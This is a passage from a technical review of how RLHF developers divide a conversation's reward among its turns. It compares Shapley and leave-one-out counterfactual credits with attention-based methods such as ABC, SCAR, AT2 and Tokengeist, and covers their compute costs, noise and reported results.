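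Feng and colleagues report that annotating 7,500 dialogues took 20 hours on two A100 graphics processors, or 9.6 seconds per dialogue. Elsewhere in the paper, the 20 hours also include training the reward model. At 196 simulations per dialogue, 7,500 dialogues require about 1.5 million simulated conversations, so the two processors would have to finish 20 a second and still leave time for training, which seems very fast. If 7,500 is instead the number of labelled utterances, as the section on training details states, there would be fewer than 1,000 dialogues, and the processors would need to finish only two or three conversations a second. The 20 hours probably also exclude the judge's grading if the judge was a commercial model such as GPT-4o, which runs on its provider's hardware.

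Even so, reinforcement learning took longer than crediting, at 56 hours. Behaviour cloning took another 4 hours, so annotation and reward-model training made up a quarter of the total time.

### Noise in simulated conversations

If the score of one simulated conversation has variance σ², the difference between two averages of J conversations has variance 2σ²/J. SAVOIR averages two continuations, so the standard error of a difference is σ. Feng and colleagues don't report σ. If it is 1 point, the standard error of a single difference is larger than three of the four credits in their example with Mia.

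Shapley values average many differences, which reduces the error, but the credits also become smaller in longer conversations because more turns share the same gain. The table uses a gain of 3 points, as in Mia's dialogue, with σ = 1 and two continuations for every coalition.

| Assistant turns | Average credit | Standard error of one credit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
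| 16 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The average credit is only about twice its standard error at every length, and sampling a subset of the coalitions would add error. Of Mia's credits, only the 1.5 for the specific offer is much larger than its standard error, and the difference between her two lowest, 0.4 and 0.3, is too small to be meaningful. Halving the standard errors would take eight continuations per coalition instead of two.

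Dividing the same number of simulations differently among coalitions adds no compute. With eight turns, 82% of the noise in a turn's credit comes from four values: the score with no turns, with that turn alone, with every turn except that one, and with all turns. Errors in the no-turn and all-turn scores shift every credit by the same amount, so they don't change the ranking. Extra continuations are therefore most useful for the single-turn and all-but-one coalitions.

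For coalitions drawn at random, repeating a simulation is a poor use of the budget. If τ² is the variance between coalitions and the developer draws K of them, the variance of an average is

(τ² + σ²/J) / K

If there are enough coalitions to draw from, a fixed number of simulations K × J gives the best estimate when each of the K coalitions is simulated once (J = 1). For example, simulating 196 coalitions once each gives a better estimate than simulating 98 twice. Covert and Lee extend KernelSHAP to games in which a coalition's value varies randomly, as it does here.

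Leave-one-turn-out credit allows many more continuations per version. With eight turns, it requires only nine versions, so 196 simulated conversations would allow nearly 22 for each. The standard error would be about 0.3 for σ = 1, and the credits don't shrink just because the conversation is longer. More simulations won't fix the problems with duplicates described earlier.

When the scorer only reads transcripts, noise is a much smaller problem. A reward model normally gives the same transcript the same score every time, and rerunning an LLM judge takes far less compute than rerunning a conversation.

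### Reusing work

The counterfactual versions of a conversation don't depend on one another, so a processor can handle many at once. Batching them shortens the wait but leaves the amount of computation the same. Reusing the computation for text that the versions share lowers the total.

As a language model processes a transcript, it stores intermediate results for each token, which can be reused for any other transcript that begins with the same text. Removing turn t leaves everything before it unchanged, so the scorer needs to process only what comes after. For 16 turns of equal length, leave-one-turn-out credit requires processing 256 turns without reuse and 136 with reuse, counting the full transcript. Prefix differences save even more computation, because each prefix is the beginning of the next one and the scorer processes every turn only once.

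The saving is largest for exact Shapley values. Each coalition's transcript is a smaller coalition's transcript with one turn added at the end, so if the developer scores the coalitions in a suitable order, the scorer reads only one new turn for each. For an eight-turn conversation, it reads 255 turns, about 32 full conversations' worth of text, instead of 1,024. This works only if the judge's instructions come before the transcript or are short enough to repeat after each version. It also doesn't reduce how much the judge writes, so a judge that explains its reasoning before every grade will still need a lot of compute.

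Feng and colleagues reduce computation in a different way, by calculating the credits once, before reinforcement learning starts. The reward model then scores each new reply with the usual amount of computation. Their training used 2,000 steps with eight conversations per update. Calculating fresh credits for those conversations, at 196 simulations each, would take another 3.1 million simulations, about twice as many as labelling 7,500 dialogues.

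### Estimating every leave-one-out credit at once

Scoring one deletion at a time is no burden for 16 turns, but it is for thousands of tokens. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that under certain conditions the number of calls needn't grow with the length of the text. To estimate every leave-one-out value with an error proportional to ε, their method needs on the order of

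min( n, √log(1/ε) / ε )

calls. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better.

The method replaces deletion with a dial. Each piece of text has a weight that runs from 0, where the model reads it normally, to 1, where the model's attention ignores it completely. The method estimates the effect of turning the dial all the way by using information from the starting point, where all the text is present:

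1. One backward pass through the model gives the immediate effect of turning each dial slightly, for all the pieces at once.
2. Further passes turn all the dials together in random directions, which reveals how the effects bend as the dials turn further.
3. The method averages the results after discarding the most extreme ones, then deletes the few pieces with the most uncertain estimates and scores those versions directly.

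This works if the score is stable, meaning that higher-order effects fade quickly enough for the method to ignore most of them. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a developer could have for their own reward model but not for a commercial judge that returns only text.

Liaw and colleagues tested it on a model with 1 billion parameters and a prompt with 12 short documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. They directly scored the prompt with that document removed, and used eight random directions to estimate the effect of removing each of the others. The higher-order effects shrank as the theory requires, at least up to the fourth order. But they call the experiment a proof of concept and say that with 12 documents, scoring each deletion directly may be faster.

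With the constants used in the proof, reaching an error of ε = 1/16 with 95% confidence takes nearly 15,000 calls, whereas crediting 16 dialogue turns directly takes 17. Constants in proofs are usually pessimistic, and the experiment used far fewer calls, but with so few turns there is hardly anything to save. The result is more likely to help with crediting the individual sentences or tokens of a long conversation. It covers only leave-one-out values, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for Shapley values.

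## Comparison with redistribution by attention weights

Most of the methods so far assign credit by scoring conversations that never took place. Attention redistribution scores only the real conversation and takes its credits from the attention weights that the reward model already computes during scoring. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known version, Attention Based Credit (ABC), which divides a score among the tokens of a single reply but extends easily to turns.

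### From attention weights to turn credits

Most reward models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind LLMs. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head sets weights on that token and the ones before it. The weights sum to 1, and the head mixes information from those tokens in proportion to them. The reward model computes its score from whatever the last token has gathered by the end of the last layer, so ABC uses the last token's weights in that layer:

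1. The reward model reads the prompt and the complete reply and outputs a score r.
2. The developer averages the last token's weights over all the heads in the last layer.
3. The developer drops the weights on the prompt and scales the others up until they sum to 1. The result for token i is αᵢ.
4. Token i receives a reward of αᵢ × r.

In a conversation, the user's messages take the place of the prompt, and a turn's credit is the total for its tokens:

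credit of turn t = r × Σ αᵢ, summed over the tokens of turn t

Suppose a reward model scores the cancellation dialogue 8. The last token puts 30% of its attention weight on the user's messages, 7% on the question, 21% on the steps and 42% on the repetition. Excluding the user's messages and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives the three turns shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The table compares the resulting credits with those from two other rules, assuming that the question is 10 tokens long and each set of steps is 60. The weights and scores are invented.

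| Rule | Turn 1 (question) | Turn 2 (steps) | Turn 3 (steps repeated) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shares | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Attention shares of the gain only | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Score spread evenly over the tokens | 0.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Shapley values | 4/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 | 6 |

The credits in the first row sum to the whole score, including the 2 points that the judge gives an unanswered request. A developer can remove those points by scoring the conversation again without the assistant's turns and dividing only the difference between the two scores, as in the second row.

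Attention redistribution needs no removal rule, because the reward model reads the transcript as it happened, with no gaps that could lower the score. It takes only one pass through the model. It can also divide a score that the reward model didn't produce. If a user rated the conversation, a developer could train a reward model on many such ratings and use its attention weights to divide the user's actual rating among the turns. Counterfactual methods can't use a real rating in this way, because the user never rated the versions with turns removed.

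ABC normally requires the reward model and the model in training to divide text into the same tokens, so that a developer can match each share of the reward to its token. Crediting whole turns removes this limitation, because a message begins and ends in the same place however a model divides it.

Summing attention weights over a turn's tokens favours long turns, so a 60-token reply can receive a large share of the credit from many tiny weights. Averaging can favour short turns instead, and a one-word "Yes" could outrank a full explanation. The developer's choice between the two can change which turn gets the most credit.

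### What attention shares can't express

An attention weight is never negative, so every turn's credit has the same sign as the conversation score. Suppose the assistant asks a sensible question, insults the user, then gives the right steps, and the conversation scores 4 out of 10. The insult gets positive credit, and may get a lot of it, because a reward model that learned to penalize insults may give them large attention weights. If the same reward model used a scale from −5 to 5, the conversation would score −1 and the sensible question would get negative credit.

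Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that its effect is partly reduced because good and bad parts together push the score towards 0, which leaves little to distribute. This works only if 0 means "neither good nor bad", and reward models have no natural zero. Shapley credits don't have this problem if the developer subtracts v(no turns), because shifting the scale changes every v(S) by the same amount, which the subtraction cancels. Chan and colleagues suggest that DeepLIFT, an attribution method that detects negative as well as positive contributions, might give more informative rewards, but it would take much more computation.

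A second problem is that attention weight tends to concentrate near the end of the text. Cao and colleagues show this with a film review that a model wrote from the opening "While some scenes were". It says the scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a powerful and moving story. ABC gave much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the important words before it. SCAR, their Shapley method, gave +4.0 to "moving", +2.2 to "powerful", and negative credit to the words calling the scenes disturbing.

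The full stop may receive a large weight because its representation already combines the meaning of the review. By the last layer, a token's representation contains information from the text before it, so a large weight on the last sentence doesn't mean that sentence is responsible for the score. Cao and colleagues similarly object to using the last layer alone, because much of the processing that determines the score happens in earlier layers. In a conversation, weighting the end heavily would favour the closing turn, which is often a goodbye or, as in the cancellation dialogue, a repetition.

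Chan and colleagues prove that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged, as Cao and colleagues do for SCAR, but the proof has the same practical weakness. A turn's share of the reward depends on the text that comes after it. If the assistant ends with a short goodbye instead of repeating the steps, the conversation still scores 8, but turn 3 might get only a tenth of the attention weight instead of six-tenths. An update that gives each turn the rewards from that point on would credit the repetition with 4.8 points and the goodbye with 0.8, which would teach the model to end with whatever attracts the most attention.

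### How much the attention weights add

Chan and colleagues tested ABC on three tasks. GPT-2, a small model, wrote positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model gave helpful replies to single messages. They compared ABC with ordinary RLHF, which gives the whole score at the end of the text, and with spreading the score evenly over all the tokens. The table shows the average reward during training with 95% confidence intervals.

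| Task | Whole score at the end | Even spread | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Attention shares scored highest on every task, though the methods did not clearly differ on summarization. On dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens produced 0.66 points of the 0.77-point gain over ordinary RLHF, although this uses no information about which tokens mattered. Smaller, more frequent rewards are themselves easier to learn from. When Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be longer, ordinary RLHF became unstable, but the other two methods stayed stable.

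The review task provides the best evidence that the weights themselves are useful. ABC matched ordinary RLHF's highest reward in less than half as many training steps. When Chan and colleagues took the weights from the model being trained instead of the reward model, this advantage largely disappeared. The reward model's attention therefore seems to contain some information about what makes a review positive, at least on a task where a few emotional words can decide the score.

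They also compared the dialogue models' replies using AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic evaluation that agrees well with human preferences. ABC's replies beat those from ordinary RLHF in 69.3% of cases. They don't report this comparison between ABC and the even spread, so the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from attention.

### Shapley credits against attention within one reply

Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, again within single replies. SCAR treats tokens, phrases or sentences as players, depending on the length of the text, and scores each coalition with the missing parts left blank. The three tasks were similar to those above. They used Chan and colleagues' code for the reviews and the helpful replies, but had trouble reproducing the summarization results, so they switched to another implementation for that task, with a 1-billion-parameter model.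 The table shows the average reward on test prompts after training, over five random seeds.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Even spread | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Helpful replies | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

Redistribution by attention weights scored 2.85 ± 0.21 on summaries, a little under halfway from the even spread's score to SCAR's. SCAR also did better than attention weights on the other two tasks.

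LLM judges also preferred SCAR, though by smaller margins. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1,000 summaries and chose SCAR's over ABC's in 60.3% of cases. For helpful replies, GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's in 54.9% of cases. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so neither result is likely to be due to chance.

SCAR's margins over ordinary RLHF were almost the same, at 61.2% and 56.3%. That is odd, because ABC had raised the reward for summaries from 1.60 to 2.85. If the summaries had improved that much, SCAR should have won by less against ABC than against ordinary RLHF. Some of ABC's gain may therefore have come from raising the reward in ways that didn't improve the judge's verdicts. Chan and colleagues warn that a method that optimizes the reward better could make this kind of overfitting worse, although they didn't observe it in their experiments.

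For helpful replies, spreading the reward evenly beat ordinary RLHF in Chan and colleagues' experiment but lost to it in Cao and colleagues', with the same code and what appear to be the same models. The measurements may explain the difference, because an average over all of training favors fast learning, while a test after training measures only the final model. Several cells also report a spread of 0.00, which is puzzling because separate training runs rarely agree to two decimal places. The five seeds may have varied less than the figures suggest. SCAR's lead over attention is probably real, since it appears in both the rewards and the judges' verdicts, but its size is uncertain.

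SCAR needs more computation than ABC, and whether the results justify it depends on the size of the players. Cao and colleagues plotted reward against GPU hours for the summarization task. With single tokens as players, SCAR gained reward more slowly than ABC because every reply required so many calls to the reward model. With phrases as players, it reached higher rewards than all the other methods in the same time. The curves show one run of each method, so they are weak evidence about small differences.

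Another method, *RED* (2024), redistributes a reply's score over its tokens, and its experiments include ABC as a baseline in question answering and summarization. Like SCAR, it works within single replies. Shapley values should be easier to compute for turns, since a conversation has far fewer turns than a reply has tokens. But SCAR leaves blank space inside a sentence, which differs from removing a whole message, so its results don't show how well a reward model would score a conversation with missing turns.

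### Does attention reveal influence?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Jain and Wallace, compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word, and the effect of leaving the word out. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same output. According to a review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they found no consistent correlation between the weights and the other measures, and found many alternative weightings that produced similar outputs.

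*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated the tests on models that predict outcomes from medical notes. Attention correlated only modestly with gradients in a recurrent network, and more closely in a simpler model.

There are two reasons not to take these findings as a refutation. First, the other measures aren't ground truth either. Gradients are hard to interpret, according to the study of clinical notes, and leave-one-out has the faults described earlier, such as giving no credit to either copy of the steps in the cancellation dialogue. If a reward model attended to those copies, its attention weights would differ from the leave-one-out scores and be more accurate. Second, the model may still have used its attention weights even if other weights would have produced the same output.

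The second reply works for someone who wants to know how a particular model reached its answer, but it is less useful to a developer dividing a score among turns. If two reward models give every conversation the same score but have different attention weights, ABC will credit the turns differently, and the scores can't show which credits are better. Removing turns has a similar weakness when the reward model has never seen transcripts with gaps, but it does measure how the score changes.

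The most favourable evidence for attention comes from choosing heads instead of averaging them. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, studied models that answer a question by copying words from a document. To find the components that the answer causally depends on, they ran a model on the original text and on a corrupted version, copied one component's internal activity from the corrupted run into the original run, and measured how much less probable the answer became. About ten heads accounted for most of the effect. One of these put almost all its attention weight on the passage that contained the answer, while other heads spread their weight widely or put it in the wrong place. Basu and colleagues report that this head located the source of answers better than strong competing methods, with no extra computation.

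But the head still attended to the answer in the document when the model ignored the document and answered from memory. So even a carefully chosen head can attend strongly to text that has no effect on the output. A reward model could likewise attend to an apology that doesn't change the score.

Attention weights are perhaps most safely used as a hint about rewards. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a method for learning a reward function when people judge only whole sequences of actions. It uses attention weights to measure how important each action was for predicting what happened next. An action can be important in this sense without being valuable, so the weights don't set the rewards directly. The method uses them in a second training objective alongside people's preferences, which can outweigh them.

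### Learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use experiments with missing text to decide how far to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, estimates how much each part of a prompt influenced the text that a model wrote. It gives every head in every layer a coefficient θ and computes

score of a source = Σ θ × (attention that the head pays to the source)

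The sum runs over all the heads, and a source can be a token or a sentence. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 altered versions of each, hiding each source from the model's attention with probability ½. They recorded how probable the model's original text was in each version, then chose the coefficients that best predicted the changes in this probability. This takes about 64,000 passes through the model, but only once, because a new example needs no altered versions.

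AT2 performed about as well as a method that makes a substantial number of altered versions of every new example and fits a separate linear model to them. It also beat both gradients and a plain average over heads. The plain average did quite poorly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still performed well. Using AT2's coefficients takes less than half the time of a single pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights.

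The coefficients worked nearly as well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned them from general instructions as when they learned them from examples of the task itself. In a test that mixes two relevant passages with several irrelevant ones, removing the passages with the lowest AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than pruning based on 32 altered versions did.

These results concern the text a model writes, but a developer could adapt the method to a reward model by learning coefficients that predict changes in the conversation score. The coefficients can be negative, so a turn could earn negative credit. Nobody appears to have tried this with dialogue turns.

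Such credits would be closer to Shapley values than to leave-one-turn-out credits. When every turn is missing half the time, the best linear fit for one conversation credits each turn with its unweighted average contribution over all subsets of the other turns, which is called the Banzhaf value in game theory. In the cancellation dialogue, the Banzhaf values are 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, close to the Shapley values of 4/3, 7/3 and 7/3, although they sum to 6.5 instead of 6. AT2 would approximate such credits for conversations it hasn't seen, so it would also have their faults, including equal credit for the repetition and any penalty for incoherent transcripts.

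AT2 would save less computation for turns than for tokens. Leaving out one turn at a time takes 67,500 passes for 7,500 eight-turn conversations, about as many as AT2 needs for training. Exact Shapley values take 256 passes per conversation, so they would use as many passes as AT2's training after 250 conversations.

### Tracing an answer back through a conversation

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) compared attention with ablation, the removal of parts of the input, across the turns of real agent conversations. It examined where the information in an answer came from, not which turn earned a score. In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that their travel insurance will give a full refund. That claim depends on the customer's health reason, given five turns earlier, and on an insurance field in a booking that the assistant had looked up well before that. Averaged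 attention gave its highest score to the turn just before the claim, although that turn confirmed a cancellation and didn't mention insurance.

Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. Once an assistant has restated a fact, later turns draw on the restatement, and the original source gets little weight. To correct for this, Tokengeist finds the turns that the answer drew on, treats each one written by the assistant as a new answer to explain, and repeats the search until it reaches something the user or the system wrote. When it reaches the result of a tool call, it moves directly to the turn that made the call.

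The benchmark has 3,970 passages from 685 conversations, and each passage has a graph of the turns it depended on. The table shows edge F1, which measures how well the predicted links between turns match the graph, with 100 as a perfect match. Each figure is an average over four models with up to 8 billion parameters. ConFETTI and TauBench are the two collections of conversations.

| Scorer | Passes per call | ConFETTI, one step | ConFETTI, repeated | TauBench, one step | TauBench, repeated |
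|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over all layers and heads | 1 | 38.4 | 70.3 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| AT2 | 1 | 40.2 | 72.4 | 18.1 | 54.5 |
| ContextCite (ablation) | 64 | 38.1 | 65.8 | 17.1 | 48.6 |

ContextCite hides random sets of sentences from the model's attention and fits a linear model to the changes in the answer's probability. Attention, ablation and ContextCite were about equally accurate in a single step, and repeating the search improved all three far more than switching between them did. Attention was more accurate than ablation on average, but ablation did better on TauBench with two of the four models. With the repeated search, attention took about 0.6 seconds per passage on ConFETTI and 1.2 on TauBench, while ContextCite took 23 and 70 seconds.

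The comparison is harder on ablation than a test on whole turns would be. A typical ConFETTI conversation has 77 sentences, and ContextCite had to estimate the effect of each one from 64 altered versions. A conversation of eight turns would have only eight effects to estimate. Accuracy was also measured against graphs that LLMs drew, and people checked only a sample of them. The graphs show where information came from, which isn't always what the answer depended on. If a fact appears in two turns, removing one may not change the answer. An ablation method that then assigns that turn no influence is right about influence, even if it is scored as wrong against the graph.

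Attention from a single kind of scorer wouldn't always be reliable either. AttnTrace averages attention over 30 random subsets of the text, which took 30 passes per call, and it scored only 42.5 and 20.8 with the repeated search.

Provenance collapse probably affects scoring too. A reward model that reads a complete conversation may weight the last message that states the solution and overlook the earlier one where it was found. On ConFETTI, one step of averaged attention recovered 65.0% of the original sources that were one link from the answer and within four turns of it, but 29.9% of those that were two or three links away and also within four turns. The repeated search recovered 90.4% and 91.4%, respectively. The number of restatements therefore matters even when sources are similarly close to the answer in the text.

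Links like these could help identify repeated turns. The Shapley value gave the best division of credit in the cancellation dialogue when it counted only orders in which the steps join before their repetition, but someone had to identify the repetition. Tokengeist could detect that turn 3 drew on turn 2. However, it would probably also link turn 2 to the question, because the steps depend on the plan that the user named in reply. Requiring the question to join first would remove its credit. A developer would still need to distinguish copies from turns that build on earlier ones, perhaps by checking how similar the messages are.

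### Which method for which use

Attention is most useful when there are many small units to credit. A reply of several hundred tokens has far too many coalitions to score, and even leaving out one token at a time takes hundreds of passes. Conversations usually have few enough turns that a reward model can score the altered transcripts directly. Attention then saves too little compute to justify credits that can't be negative and may favour the last turn. It saves much more if each coalition needs its own simulated conversations, though it measures something different from ablation or Shapley values.

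Attention is also worth trying when a developer doesn't trust the scorer on altered transcripts, or wants to use real users' ratings directly. It requires access to the reward model's weights, which rules out commercial judges that return only text. To trace information in conversations written by a closed model, Tang and colleagues had an open model read them. This wouldn't work as well for scores, because the open model's attention would show what matters to its own score, not the judge's. Developers who use attention in training should also compare it with spreading the reward evenly, which accounted for most of ABC's gain in dialogue.

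Counterfactual scoring is better for finding a harmful turn, since it can assign negative credit to one message in an otherwise good conversation. It is also better for checking the other methods. A developer with a large collection of conversations could score altered versions of a sample, learn attention-head coefficients from those scores as AT2 does, and credit the remaining conversations with one pass each. Comparing the attention-based and counterfactual credits on the sample would also show how often they disagree.

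No published experiment appears to compare attention with Shapley values or leave-one-turn-out credit for dividing a conversation's score among its turns. The closest is the ablation by Feng and colleagues, whose four variants include credits assigned by an LLM but none based on attention. Adding an attention-based variant would take little extra computation. The attention weights would come from a reward model trained to predict the score of a whole SOTOPIA dialogue, and the utterance-level reward model could be trained on the resulting shares, as it is on Shapley credits. The comparison should include an even split of the score and several training runs of each variant, because the effects may be small. In Feng and colleagues' ablation, simulated continuations and Shapley values each raised the score by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, and by 0.5 together.
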